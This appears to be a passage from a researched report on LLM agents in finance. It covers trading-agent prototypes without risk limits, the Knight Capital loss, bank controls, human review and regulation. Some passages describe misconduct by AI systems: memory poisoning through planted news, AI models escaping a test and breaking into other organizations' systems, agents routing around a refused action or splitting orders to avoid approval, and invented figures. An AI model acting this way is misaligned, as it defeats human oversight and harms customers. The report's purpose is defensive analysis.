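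None of the seven releases enforced a stop-loss, a position limit or a drawdown limit outside the LLM. The stop-loss in TradingAgents is only a field that the model fills in for its report, and the one in FinAgent belongs to a strategy that the program never runs. QuantAgent's paper describes a stop-loss that is missing from its code.

The releases are research prototypes that can't send orders, so the missing limits could not have cost anyone money. The code scored better than the paper on 21 ratings, 10 of them because it can't send orders. That advantage disappears once a developer connects the program to a brokerage account, and the developer then has to add the limits or rely on the broker's.

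The code also has weaknesses that could defeat a log or a limit. TradingAgents saves the model's text in a record of past decisions, and that text can include the marker that separates one entry from the next. Someone who plants the right words in a news story could therefore create a false past decision, which the agent would later read as its own. ContestTrade runs model-written code directly on the operator's computer. If a planted headline led the model to write harmful code, that code might be able to change a limit stored on the same machine. Limits are safer on the broker's system, where the agent's program can't reach them.

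### Knight Capital's loss in 2012

The US broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 2012 because fast trading software ran without adequate limits. It is the best-documented case of its kind, although the software contained no LLM. This account follows the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), which Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

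Knight used a program called a router to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. In late July 2012, a technician installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth. That server still contained an old function, Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on.

Power Peg originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when a customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved this count to another part of the program and never tested Power Peg again. On August 1, 2012, orders with the reused setting reached the eighth server and started Power Peg, which kept sending orders without checking whether the customers' orders were already filled.

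Within about 45 minutes, 212 small customer orders had led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight held about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy, and had sold short about $3.15 billion of others.

Between 8:01 a.m. and the market's opening at 9:30, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails with the error message "Power Peg disabled". The company had not set up these emails as alerts, staff generally didn't read them, and nobody acted on them before trading began.

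Knight also had a $2 million position limit on the account that collected the unwanted trades, but no software connected this limit to the sending of orders. The unwanted positions grew to about $6.65 billion, an average increase of roughly $2.5 million per second. At that pace, an automatic limit would have stopped the orders after about one second.

Instead, Knight relied on people to watch a screen. The screen didn't show the limits, sent no alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. Senior staff saw the positions growing but couldn't quickly tell where they came from. The technology team then removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, which started Power Peg on those servers too. Knight had no written procedure for when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

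A simple check that compared the orders leaving Knight's router with those entering it would have exposed the fault and could have stopped the excess orders. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but the router never received this information.

Before the August loss, which came from faulty code, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million because of false data. In October 2011, it ran a weekend test with artificial data, and one of its trading desks was still using that data to quote prices when the market opened on Monday. Knight then added an item to a checklist and restricted that one system, but it did not review its controls as a whole. The SEC found that Knight had no mechanism to test whether its systems were relying on stale data.

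An LLM agent that needs minutes for each decision sends orders more slowly than Knight's router did, but it can still send too many before anyone intervenes. The crypto agents, for example, placed 4,938 sell orders in three hours.

### How US banks tightened their controls in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped the controls of a cybersecurity test and broke into systems at other organizations, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Several US banks then assembled teams to look for similar weaknesses in their own systems. Reuters later reported that large and mid-sized banks were tightening controls on their own agents (see Hindustan Times, *US banks tighten AI agent controls after OpenAI and Hugging Face incidents*). The report relies on unnamed sources, and the number of sources varies by claim.

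| Control | What the banks are doing | Number of sources |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials | Restricting which systems and activities an agent's login can reach | Two |
| Running time | Limiting how long an agent can keep working | One |
| Amount of work | Limiting how much an agent can do | One |
| Logs | Keeping activity records, passwords and security controls out of agents' reach | Three |
| Kill switches | Reviewing ways to disconnect an agent and find any processes it started | Four |
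| Backups | Testing how fraud detection, loan processing and financial-crime reviews would continue without the agent | One |

The banks already had some of these controls and tested or extended them. BNY, for example, already restricted its agents' access to company information in 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Adopting AI Agents After Seeing Benefits of AI Chatbots*. Peter Chapman, chief technology officer at Grasshopper Bank, told American Banker that his bank was paying attention to the data and privileges its models have and to keeping clear records of their actions.

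Banks can also restrict customers' agents. IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* reports that Citigroup doesn't let outside agents log in to customer accounts but does let approved services read account data.

One of the Reuters sources said the July incident showed that written instructions alone may not stop an agent from taking unwanted actions. The new controls therefore restrict what an agent can do, but none of those in the table checks whether a figure is true. An agent with the right login and time left on its limit could still freeze Lopez's account because of someone else's conviction. Better logs would help the bank find the cause afterward.

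The backup plans matter because switching off a fraud agent can cause harm. If it was investigating 1,000 alerts a day, someone has to take those over, or the bank must release the payments or leave them on hold. In American Banker's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting*, the consultant Sultan Meghji recommends slowing the system down, then restricting what it can do, then requiring a person's approval, before stopping it completely. Sumeet Chabria, another consultant, doesn't count an untested kill switch as a control, and says a bank needs to decide in advance who may use the switch, what triggers it, what takes over, and who informs the regulator and customers.

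### Whether 72% of banks lack a kill switch

The headline of that American Banker article overstates the survey behind it. Wolters Kluwer (2026), which sells compliance software and services, asked 230 US banking professionals which area of AI risk their bank was least prepared for. About 38% chose reporting AI failures to regulators, and about 34% chose kill-switch protocols. The 72% is the sum of these two groups.

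The survey can't determine what share of banks have no kill switch, because it asked respondents for their bank's weakest area. If a bank has a kill switch that it considers inadequate, its employee could still choose that as the weakest area. If a bank has no kill switch but is even worse at reporting failures, its employee would choose reporting. The share of banks without a kill switch could therefore be lower or higher than 34%. The answers also come from individuals, so 34% of respondents isn't necessarily 34% of banks.

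Wolters Kluwer contributed to the confusion by describing the result in two ways. Its *AI Risk and Governance Index* (2026) describes these areas as having the "weakest preparedness", which fits the question, but its press release says the 34% reported that kill-switch protocols "aren't in place". Wang and Saxena repeat the stronger claim that 72% of US banks lack kill switches or failure-reporting protocols. Corporate Compliance Insights correctly reports that 72% named one of the two as their least prepared area.

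About 79 of the survey's 230 respondents considered kill switches their bank's weakest area in managing AI risk. The survey covered AI models in general, not only agents, and Wolters Kluwer published the results in May 2026, before the July incident that led banks to review their controls.

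## How people review an agent's decisions

Software can reject a figure that has no source, but it can't always tell whether the Maria Lopez in a news article is the bank's customer. A person has to judge such cases, and the bank or broker has to decide whether that person steps in before the agent acts, while it is working, or afterward.

### Before, during or after the action

A person can approve each of an agent's actions in advance, supervise the agent as it works, or check its decisions afterward. Only advance approval lets a person stop the first mistake, because the agent proposes each action and waits until a person accepts or rejects it. A supervised agent acts on its own while a person watches and can pause it or reverse what it has done. In checks afterward, a reviewer reopens a sample of finished cases to estimate how often the agent is wrong.

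The choice depends on how fast the action has to happen, how much harm a mistake does, and whether anyone can undo it.

| Action | Time available | Harm from a mistake | Can anyone undo it? | Suitable review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card payment | Seconds | Usually one failed purchase or one fraudulent charge | Often, by a second attempt or a refund | Automatic decision, with a sample checked afterward |
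| Account closure | Days | The customer loses access to salary and bill payments | Slowly, and not the missed payments | Approval by a person |
| $500 trade | Minutes | Small | Only at the current price | Supervision, with a sample checked afterward |
| $50,000 trade | Minutes to hours | Possibly thousands of dollars | Only at the current price | Approval by a person |

Wire transfers also need approval. "There's really no undo button on a wire transfer," Wealth.com co-founder Danny Lohrfink said in The Daily Upside's *Why Some Banks Are Blocking AI Access*.

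Prices can move while an order waits for approval. By the formula used earlier for stale prices, a half-hour wait exposes a $50,000 order to a typical move of about $260 in either direction, which is small next to the $2,381 loss on the invented earnings. For a $500 order, the typical move is under $3, but half an hour of a reviewer's time costs far more than most mistakes on a trade that size.

Supervision works only if the supervisor can react before the losses grow. If an agent makes a $500 trade every four minutes and its supervisor needs ten minutes to notice a problem, two or three more trades go through. Knight Capital's staff were supervising their router, but it traded faster than they could react.

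### What it takes to review every alert

Suppose a bank has 2,000 alerts a day and a person spends 20 minutes on each:

2,000 × 20 minutes = 40,000 minutes ≈ 667 hours

667 ÷ 8 ≈ 83 people

This assumes that all 83 employees work eight hours without a break. If alerts arrive every day of the year and each person works 220 days, the bank needs about 138 employees.

An agent's summary could cut review time to five minutes per alert and the number of reviewers needed each day to 21. But much of the time saved would come from reading the summary instead of the records behind it, and a reviewer who does that may miss a case of mistaken identity.

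Better detection saves time without this problem. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a system that finds money mules and sends 302 alerts a month to three full-time analysts. If each analyst works 160 hours a month, they could spend about 95 minutes on every alert. The share of alerts worth investigating rose from 61% to over 89% with the new system. That result covers one month and doesn't show how many mules the system missed.

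### What a sample can miss

A bank that can't review everything can check a random sample. If 1% of the agent's decisions are wrong, the chance that 100 randomly chosen cases contain no error is:

0.99^100 ≈ 37%

Suppose a bank's agent makes 2,000 decisions a day and gets 1% of them wrong, or about 20. If the bank reviews a random sample of 100 decisions, there is more than a one-in-three chance that the sample will contain no errors. Even with an error rate of 3%, that chance is about 5%. To have a 95% chance of including at least one error when the rate is 1%, the bank needs to review about 300 cases, which takes 100 hours at 20 minutes each.

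Missed frauds are harder to find because they are so rare. In Sharma's test set, about one in 560 uncertain cases was fraud. At that rate, a random sample of 100 would have about a 16% chance of containing any fraud, so the bank would learn almost nothing from it about how many frauds the agent clears. The bank can take more of its sample from high-scoring cases that the agent closed, or insert old cases with known outcomes, which also test the reviewers.

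### Whether reviewers catch the mistake

These calculations assume that reviewers recognize an error when they see it. Automation bias can stop them from doing so, because it leads people to discount information that contradicts an automated output, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

In *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021), three professional fraud analysts reviewed online purchases that a scoring model was uncertain about, first with only the transaction data and then with the model's score as well. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) repeated the test with the same analysts under more realistic conditions.

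| | Jesus and colleagues | Amarasinghe and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Share of fraud in the sample | 50% | 15% |
| Transactions per condition | 200 | 500 |
| Could analysts escalate a case? | No | Yes |
| Accuracy, data only | 62.0% | 76.6% |
| Accuracy, data and score | 51.0% | 82.2% |
| Average time, data only | 59.5 seconds | 79.2 seconds |
| Average time, data and score | 44.6 seconds | 51.3 seconds |

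The score made the analysts faster in both studies, though practice may explain some of this because the data-only stage always came first. Accuracy fell in the first study, but the fall was only weakly significant (p = 0.08), and the artificial sample contained far more fraud than the analysts normally see. Accuracy rose in the second study because the analysts blocked fewer honest customers. They caught about half of the frauds with or without the score, and the cost of their mistakes did not fall significantly. With the score, they also escalated 2.2% of cases instead of 5.9%.

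Neither experiment involved an LLM agent or a planted false figure. Average accuracy also doesn't show how often analysts gave up a correct judgment because of the score. Bagashvili (2025), in *AI for Anti-Money Laundering*, did test an LLM tool, with 52 AML employees at a bank in Georgia. He measured time, accuracy, satisfaction and confidence, but the averages could be good even if staff sometimes accepted a wrong answer.

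The closest test of whether people catch false figures comes from outside finance. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) showed 2,784 online workers ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. The researchers told workers that an AI had extracted the value shown with each table, but they had written the values themselves and planted errors in some. Workers caught 82% of values with wrong digits and about 77% of values taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors when spotting them required understanding the rules for a valid figure.

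People with a favorable view of AI missed more errors. A bonus for the most accurate workers made no clear difference. When workers had to supply a correction for each value they rejected, they rejected fewer values, including fewer correct ones.

The workers had no professional stake in the answers, so bank staff might do better. But the workers had an easier task than many investigators, because the original table was on the same screen as the claim. The experiment had no group without AI suggestions, so difficult tables, rather than automation bias, may have caused some of the misses.

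Sampling is less reliable when reviewers miss errors. If 1% of decisions are wrong and reviewers recognize 31% of the errors they see, they will find no errors in a sample of 100 about 73% of the time. If they recognized every error, this would happen about 37% of the time.

Experts are less prone to automation bias on tasks that fit their jobs. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of the bias and four without. Five of the nine used online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise. All four studies without evidence of the bias used experts on tasks that fit their jobs, and the other studies that did so found much weaker evidence of it.

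Wrong advice from an AI can still mislead trained experts. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumor cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI's estimate. They abandoned a correct judgment for wrong advice in 38 of 560 assessments (7%) and used the AI's advice to correct a mistake in 29. Time pressure made the harmful changes larger but no more frequent. NEJM Clinician describes a randomized trial in which 44 physicians could consult ChatGPT on six fictitious cases. Those whose ChatGPT answers contained deliberate errors had significantly lower diagnostic scores, even though they had completed a 20-hour course on AI.

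Human judgment is also imperfect. In *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection* (2026), human advisers endorsed high-risk fraudulent investments 13–14% of the time, while AI models almost never did. But the models were overcautious about low-risk investments, endorsing 44.1% of them compared with the humans' 78.3%. A bank that replaces an agent's verdict with a person's may therefore reject fewer low-risk investments but miss more fraud.

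### What the reviewer has to see

Suppose a broker's employee receives this request: "Quarterly earnings of $1.31 exceed the $1.20 minimum. Buy 200 shares at $50?" The earnings figure is fabricated, but nothing in the request looks wrong. The employee can catch the error only by seeing the data service's reply, where the earnings field is empty, or the company's filing. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) makes the general point that the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action itself.

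The request should therefore show the original record beside each important claim, opened at the relevant line, with its date and unit. In Maria Lopez's case, the two women's ages should appear side by side. The reviewer also needs to know which searches failed. Torres and colleagues suggest stating how uncertain the system is and which missing evidence would change its recommendation.

Adding explanations to a model's output does little to make reviewers more accurate. When Amarasinghe and colleagues added explanations of the model's score, analysts became slower and more confident but no more accurate. They performed similarly when the explanations used random or irrelevant features. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), LLM-written analysis did not significantly change how accurately people predicted incomes or repeat offenses, or how often they followed a wrong prediction. Analysts who used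 the money-mule system said its LLM-written narratives reduced their mental effort, which is useful only if the narratives are right.

The software must also carry out the exact action an employee approved. If the employee approves an order for 200 shares at $50, the software should send that order, and it should ask for approval again if the agent changes the quantity or price.

### The case against constant approval requests

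People who receive many requests may stop reading them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its programming agent approve 97% of permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so that figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. But in a separate experiment, 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command among the ordinary requests, and only 13.6% rejected it. About 17% rejected it when it appeared early in a session, compared with about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

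Anthropic published the results to support replacing most requests with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also had little to lose in a test environment. But the danger was visible in the command itself, whereas an order based on invented earnings looks like any other order.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of software agents, also found problems with user review, which contributed to 105 of the 290 incidents it examined. In 80 of those 105, the user had let the agent act without asking. A busy employee might do the same. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. Goss and colleagues warn that reviewers may rubber-stamp decisions in high-volume bank work and argue that having a person review every step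 could cancel out the agent's efficiency.

The usual response is to require human approval only for consequential actions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends tiers of approval, a signal of how reversible each action is, and an agent that pauses if nobody answers. Suppose the bank's agent proposes an account freeze or closure in 5% of its 2,000 daily alerts. Reviewing those 100 cases would take about four people, and checking 300 of the other cases each week would take two or three more. The bank would then need about seven reviewers instead of 83, but the agent would close most alerts without human review. A rule like Sharma's, which sends a person certain cases where the agent and the scoring model disagree, could add some doubtful cases to those reviewed.

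Approval tiers can fail if the agent's actions fall just below the threshold. Goss and colleagues warn that a group of agents could learn to avoid approval this way without being told to. If trades above $10,000 need approval, for example, an agent could place five orders of $9,900 for the same stock without it. The threshold should therefore apply to the total over a day or longer.

People can also approve a plan once instead of approving every step, which *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes as one way to reduce fatigue. They seem to read plans more carefully, since Anthropic's users reject 39% of them. But a customer can approve a sensible plan, such as "buy 200 shares if earnings exceed $1.20", before the false $1.31 earnings figure exists, so the figures still need to be checked when the agent acts.

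### Refusals, independent tests and appeals

Staff who review an agent's proposals need the authority to reject them without a manager's consent, or they can only observe. They also need enough time to check the records. A bank encourages approval if it judges staff by cases closed per hour, or if a rejection takes three forms and an approval takes one click.

A refusal also has to cover other ways the agent could achieve the same aim. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents are designed to look for another way after a person denies permission. If an investigator refuses to freeze Lopez's account, the agent might place a new 24-hour hold on each of her payments, which would have much the same effect. The software should block further restrictions based on the same evidence until a person reopens the case.

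The people who run an agent should not be the only ones who test it. A team that promised faster investigations has a reason to choose easy test cases or to count doubtful case closures as correct. Goss and colleagues recommend defined roles such as agent owner, validator and steward. In a bank, the owner could answer for the agent's daily work, and a validator in another department could choose the samples, plant the test cases and suspend the agent if it fails. Separating these roles achieves little if the validator reports to the owner. The steward could look after the agent's data and permissions.

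Customers need a way to challenge a decision because they often know facts that the bank's records lack. Lopez, for example, can prove her age in a minute. Her appeal should go to someone who did not approve the freeze, sees the original article and can restore her account the same day. If the agent handles the appeal by rereading its own case summary, it will find the same conviction. While the appeal is open, the bank could allow rent and other essential payments.

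If Lopez wins, the bank should correct every record that relied on the article. It has to check any suspicious activity report without being asked, because she can't appeal a report she may not know about.

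## What supervisors expect, and who bears the loss

An appeal can unfreeze Maria Lopez's account, but someone still has to pay for the rent she missed. Who pays depends on who ran the agent and which rules apply. US bank regulators have published guidance on agents but no binding rules specific to agents. When the agent belongs to a customer, banks and brokers have used their contracts to make the customer bear the losses.

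### US guidance on models leaves agents out

In April 2026, three US agencies replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk management, along with a 2021 statement on models for anti-money-laundering checks. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) defines a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into estimates.

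This definition covers a model that scores payments but not a fixed rule, which involves no such theory. The agencies also left out generative and agentic AI, so if a bank copied Sharma's design, the guidance would cover the classifier but not the agent that gives the verdict.

The agencies recommend testing the classifier before first use, comparing its scores with real outcomes, and continuing to monitor it. They also recommend "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts independent of the developers and with enough standing to get the model changed. For tools their guidance leaves out, the agencies expect a bank to set controls through its general risk management, so a bank could hold its agent to the same standard as the classifier.

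The guidance is not enforceable, even for the classifier. The agencies won't criticize a bank just for departing from it, but they can act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or an unsafe banking practice. They expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the agencies also plan to request information about banks' use of AI, including agents.

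### The OCC's framework for examiners

On November 4, the OCC issued a framework for its examiners, who inspect national banks. The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) takes its title from the federal government's new term for AI, including ordinary LLM agents.

The OCC groups 16 topics under six pillars. The last column of the table, which is not from the OCC, applies each pillar to an agent like the one in Lopez's case.

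| Pillar | What examiners consider | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the bank allows the agent to do | The agent may hold a payment for 24 hours but not close an account |
| Risk | What happens if the agent is wrong | An innocent customer can't pay her rent |
| Control | What prevents wrong or unauthorized actions | Software compares the customer's age with the age in the article |
| Oversight | Who monitors the agent and who is accountable | A named manager receives the error rate from sampled cases |
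| Resilience | How the bank contains a failure and recovers | Staff take over the alerts and correct the affected records |
| Assurance | What shows that the controls still work | Auditors plant a case of mistaken identity |

The framework also sorts uses of AI into four tiers. Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) describes Tier 4 as the lowest risk, covering uses that expose no customer data and remain under full human control. Tier 1 covers systems with significant autonomy that can affect customers or finances. An agent that freezes accounts by itself would probably belong in Tier 1. One that only drafts case summaries would fall in a lower-risk tier, but its access to customer data should keep it out of Tier 4.

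Examiners can use seven factors to choose a tier, according to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026). One is provenance, by which the OCC means the origin of the system, such as whether the bank built or bought it. A system with a well-documented origin could still produce a figure that has no source. Another factor, explainability, is more relevant to false figures because it includes whether the bank can trace an output.

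Two other points in the framework matter for Lopez. Staff who oversee an agent should have enough information, authority and practical ability to intervene, so a reviewer who sees only the agent's summary might not count as meaningful oversight. Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) also explains that if the agent acts outside its approved purpose, examiners may treat that as a control failure even when the result looks reasonable. A bank whose agent closes accounts without permission couldn't excuse this by showing that one belonged to a criminal.

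The framework creates no new requirements. The OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it, and Mayer Brown notes that it mostly uses "may" and "could". But examiners can refer to it during an inspection, so a bank has good reason to prepare answers. The OCC has no authority over state-chartered banks, but Steptoe notes that the Conference of State Bank Supervisors published its own framework for state examiners in September.

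Existing consumer protection law applies whether or not a bank uses AI. If the freeze on Lopez's account breaks that law, the bank can't escape responsibility by blaming the agent. It may be able to recover money from the agent's vendor, but only if their contract allows it. The National Law Review (2026) lists responsibility for model errors and customer harm among the points banks should consider in these contracts.

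### Trading rules limit the order, not the reasoning

The main US control on automated orders is the SEC's market access rule, adopted in 2010. It requires brokers that send orders to an exchange or a similar trading system to have checks that block orders above preset credit or capital limits, and orders that look wrong because of their price, size or repetition. The broker must control these checks itself, and its chief executive must certify them every year. The SEC brought its first case under the rule against Knight Capital, which paid a $12 million penalty.

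The rule applies whether a person, a fixed program or an LLM produced the order. It would catch an agent that sends the same order a thousand times, but probably not one that buys 200 shares at $50 because it invented earnings of $1.31. That order is small, correctly priced and within the customer's means. The rule doesn't require the broker to check why the customer wants the shares.

FINRA, which oversees US brokers, treats AI agents as a new risk area in its 2026 oversight report. According to The Decoder, FINRA warns that agents may act without human approval, exceed what the user intended, or make decisions that are hard to follow. It adds that general-purpose agents often lack the knowledge for complex financial tasks. FINRA recommends that brokers build safeguards, track what agents do, and decide where they need human oversight. The report isn't a rule, but FINRA's rules already require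 brokers to supervise their business.

The European Union's rules on algorithmic trading, in force since 2018, are more specific. They cover trading in which a computer decides details such as whether, when, and at what price to place an order, with little or no human involvement. An investment firm that trades this way must test its systems, set limits on orders, notify its regulator, and be able to cancel all its open orders at once. Its monitoring must raise an alert within five seconds of a problem.

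A firm that uses an LLM agent to choose its own trades fits this description. It is less clear whether a broker does when a customer's outside agent chooses the trades. The customer isn't an investment firm, so these duties don't bind her. But in both the US and the EU, she must obey the laws against market manipulation even if she uses an agent.

### The EU AI Act, the United Kingdom and Singapore

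The EU AI Act treats credit scoring as high-risk but explicitly exempts systems that detect financial fraud. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, ensure data quality, keep logs and design for human oversight, and the people who oversee a system must know about automation bias. After a delay agreed in 2026, these duties will apply to credit scoring from December 2, 2027.

Credit scoring and fraud detection can harm a customer in similar ways. The high-risk duties will apply if an agent invents a missed loan payment and lowers a customer's credit score, but generally not if it invents a fraud conviction and freezes her salary account. A bank that also uses the false conviction to refuse her a loan may lose the exception, because the system would then be helping to judge her creditworthiness.

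EU data protection law fills part of this gap. It restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that significantly affect a person, which could include an automatic freeze. It has exceptions, such as when another law authorizes the decision. A bank can also avoid the restriction by having an employee make a real decision on each freeze.

The United Kingdom has no equivalent of the AI Act. Banks and brokers there have general duties, such as seeking good outcomes for retail customers, and named senior managers are accountable for their areas. The Bank of England's November warning about agents concerned financial stability and created no new duties.

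The Monetary Authority of Singapore explicitly included AI agents in the guidelines on AI risk it proposed in November 2025. The guidelines would ask all financial institutions to keep an inventory of their AI systems, assess how much harm each could do, and match their controls to that risk. This is close to the OCC's approach of judging a system by its consequences.

### When a customer's agent buys on an invented figure

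Suppose the agent that bought 200 shares on invented earnings was Claude, which the customer had connected to her Robinhood account. She sells the shares at $46 and loses $800. Several companies played a part in the mistake. The data service returned an empty field, Anthropic's model made up the earnings figure, and Robinhood carried out the order.

Under Robinhood's terms, she bears the loss. The company warns that agents may act on incomplete or outdated information, and it accepts no responsibility for losses from their decisions. In its May announcement, Robinhood (2026) added that it does not control, supervise, monitor or audit these agents.

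Under US securities law, such a contract can't make customers waive the broker's legal duties. But the customer would still have to identify a duty that Robinhood broke. Brokers must act in a retail customer's best interest when they recommend a trade, and here the recommendation came from software that she had chosen herself. She would probably have to bear the $800 loss. Her claim would be stronger if Robinhood had bought 2,000 shares when the agent asked for 200.

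Robinhood says its support staff can compare a customer's instructions with what the agent did, which should help settle disputes (Wealth Professional, *Robinhood just made a bold move into AI-powered trading*). In this case, the comparison could count against her, because the agent appears to have followed her instructions. The empty field appears only in the agent's record of its tool calls, so she would need to have kept that record to show what went wrong.

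The outcome is less certain for the agents inside Robinhood's app, because the company supplies the tools and selects the available models. Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement*, written for employees who tested an early version, warns that the agent may produce "fabricated" output. It attributes that output to the outside company's LLM and states that nothing the agent produces is a recommendation. Customers' terms may differ. Whatever the terms say, a regulator could decide that the agent made a recommendation if it urged a customer to buy a particular stock.

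Under the agreement, turning an agent off blocks new instructions but doesn't cancel orders that Robinhood has already received, so stopping the agent may not prevent the loss. Disputes go to arbitration under the customer agreement. Arbitrators' decisions don't bind later cases, so one customer's success may not help another.

### When a customer's agent sends money to the wrong account

Suppose a bank customer gives her login to an agent and asks it to pay a builder's $1,500 invoice. The account number on the scanned invoice is unreadable, so the agent makes up a plausible one. The number belongs to a stranger, who withdraws the money.

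Under the Wells Fargo terms that took effect on November 24, customers bear the losses from an AI agent's transactions. In its notice to customers, *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026), the bank wrote that it "may" treat an agent's requests as the customer's own. The agreement itself is firmer, with a clause quoted by Faisal (2026) in *Wells Fargo's New Rule* under which an agent's transactions are "deemed to have been initiated and authorized directly by you, without further verification".

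The word "authorized" matters because federal law protects consumers against unauthorized electronic transfers. Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and its main regulation, Regulation E, a customer who promptly reports a stolen card or login can lose no more than $50. Wells Fargo also promises that customers won't pay for unauthorized card transactions they report promptly, but neither protection applies if the transfer was authorized.

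A bank can't take away these rights by contract, but they may not help in this case. Regulation E generally doesn't treat a transfer as unauthorized when the customer gave her login to the person who made it. The official interpretation gives the example of a relative or co-worker who exceeds their authority. The customer is fully liable for such transfers until she tells the bank that the person may no longer make them. If this reasoning applies to software, she would lose the $1,500 even without Wells Fargo's new clause.

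The clause also resembles how the bank already treated people acting for a customer. The May 2026 version of Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026) made customers responsible for transactions by anyone they had appointed to use their account, including transactions the customer had not wanted, "unless prohibited by applicable law".

It isn't settled whether the reasoning applies to software. The regulation refers to a "person", a term that includes companies, but doesn't mention AI agents. A court might decide that the customer gave her login to the company behind the agent, or that the agent is only a tool and she made the transfer herself. She would lose in either case, but the distinction could matter when an agent keeps acting after she has withdrawn permission. *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* (Hill, 2026) reports that financial lawyers expect agents to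 test the limits of consumer protection law and lead to litigation.

The law may override the contracts in at least two situations:

- **A thief steals the login from the AI company.** Realtid's *Bankerna*, a Swedish news report, says Citi's new terms make customers pay even if the AI tool leaks their login or someone hacks it. But the customer never gave the thief her login, so under Regulation E the transfer would probably still be unauthorized.
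- **The customer has told the bank to stop accepting the agent's instructions.** Realtid reports that Wells Fargo requires customers to keep proof that they withdrew an agent's permission and to show it on request. Under Regulation E, what matters is that she told the bank. The bank might therefore be unable to refuse a refund just because she can't prove she also disconnected the agent.

These federal protections cover consumer accounts, not business accounts, and they exclude most wire transfers. They also generally exclude transfers made to buy or sell securities through a broker, so they wouldn't help the Robinhood customer.

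Citi said it had updated its terms to make clear that customers are responsible for what third-party agents do with their accounts, according to TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers*. PNC and Citizens adopted similar terms. Citi's change doesn't apply to its own AI tools, so a customer who makes the same request through them may be in a better position.

### Why banks restrict customers' agents

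In October 2026, several large firms went further and barred outside agents from logging in. The table is based on National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (2026).

| Firm | Agent that uses the customer's login | Other access for agents |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | Not allowed | Read-only data through services such as Plaid |
| Citigroup | Not allowed | Limited read-only data through some services |
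| Charles Schwab | Not allowed | Controlled connections in development that can't move money |
| Wells Fargo | Allowed at the customer's risk, but the bank may block it | Read-only data through approved services |

JPMorgan also changed its terms so that a customer who gives an agent access despite the ban authorizes everything the agent does. The bank needs this clause because a ban is hard to enforce. An agent with the customer's password looks like the customer to the bank's systems, has all of the customer's permissions, and leaves no separate record of its actions. Schwab says it blocks 10 to 20 attempts a week by unauthorized agents to move client money, but it can count only the attempts it detects.

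The immediate trigger appears to have been the launch of Meta's personal assistant, Muse. In late October, the news site Axios reported that banks had found agents operating in customer accounts. Many had valid logins, but some seemed to lack the customer's permission, according to The Blaze (2026). TechRadar's *AI agents are going rogue inside bank accounts* points out that the reports don't establish that anyone lost money.

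Banks' security concerns about agents are real, but banks also have a commercial reason to keep agents out. Checking accounts pay about 0.1% interest on average, while alternatives pay 3.3% to 5%. An agent that moved $10,000 to an account paying 3.3% would earn the customer an extra $320 a year, and the bank would lose a cheap source of funds. One estimate is that this could cost banks $47 billion a year. If that figure is the difference in interest, customers would have to move roughly $1 trillion to $1.5 trillion.

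The investor David Sacks argues that banks should support agents that customers choose. He wrote that most of the activity in the Axios report was customers sharing their logins, not a cyberattack. He favors connections that let customers grant, limit and revoke an agent's access, with read-only access as an interim step. He considers full access with a customer's login a separate, greater risk.

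Read-only access would have stopped the agent from sending $1,500 to a stranger, but the agent could still invent a number. If it reports a balance of $3,100 when the account holds $1,300, the customer may make a payment she can't cover. Read-only access can also expose a lot of personal data. Wells Fargo's *Connect Account Information Terms and Conditions* list balances, investment holdings, tax data and dates of birth among the data customers may share.

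If an agent used an authorized connection instead of a shared login, the bank could recognize it, cap its payments and log its requests separately. Wells Fargo told American Banker that customers can withdraw an agent's permission outside the bank's systems, where the bank can't always see it. If customers granted and withdrew permission through the bank, the bank would have its own record, which could end the dispute over proof of revocation.

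US law doesn't yet settle whether banks have to offer such connections. A 2024 Consumer Financial Protection Bureau rule required banks to share account data with third parties a customer had authorized. A court blocked enforcement, and the first compliance date, April 1, 2026, passed without effect. The bureau is now revising the rule. The open questions include who counts as a customer's authorized representative and whether banks may charge for access.

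### Whether agents need new binding rules

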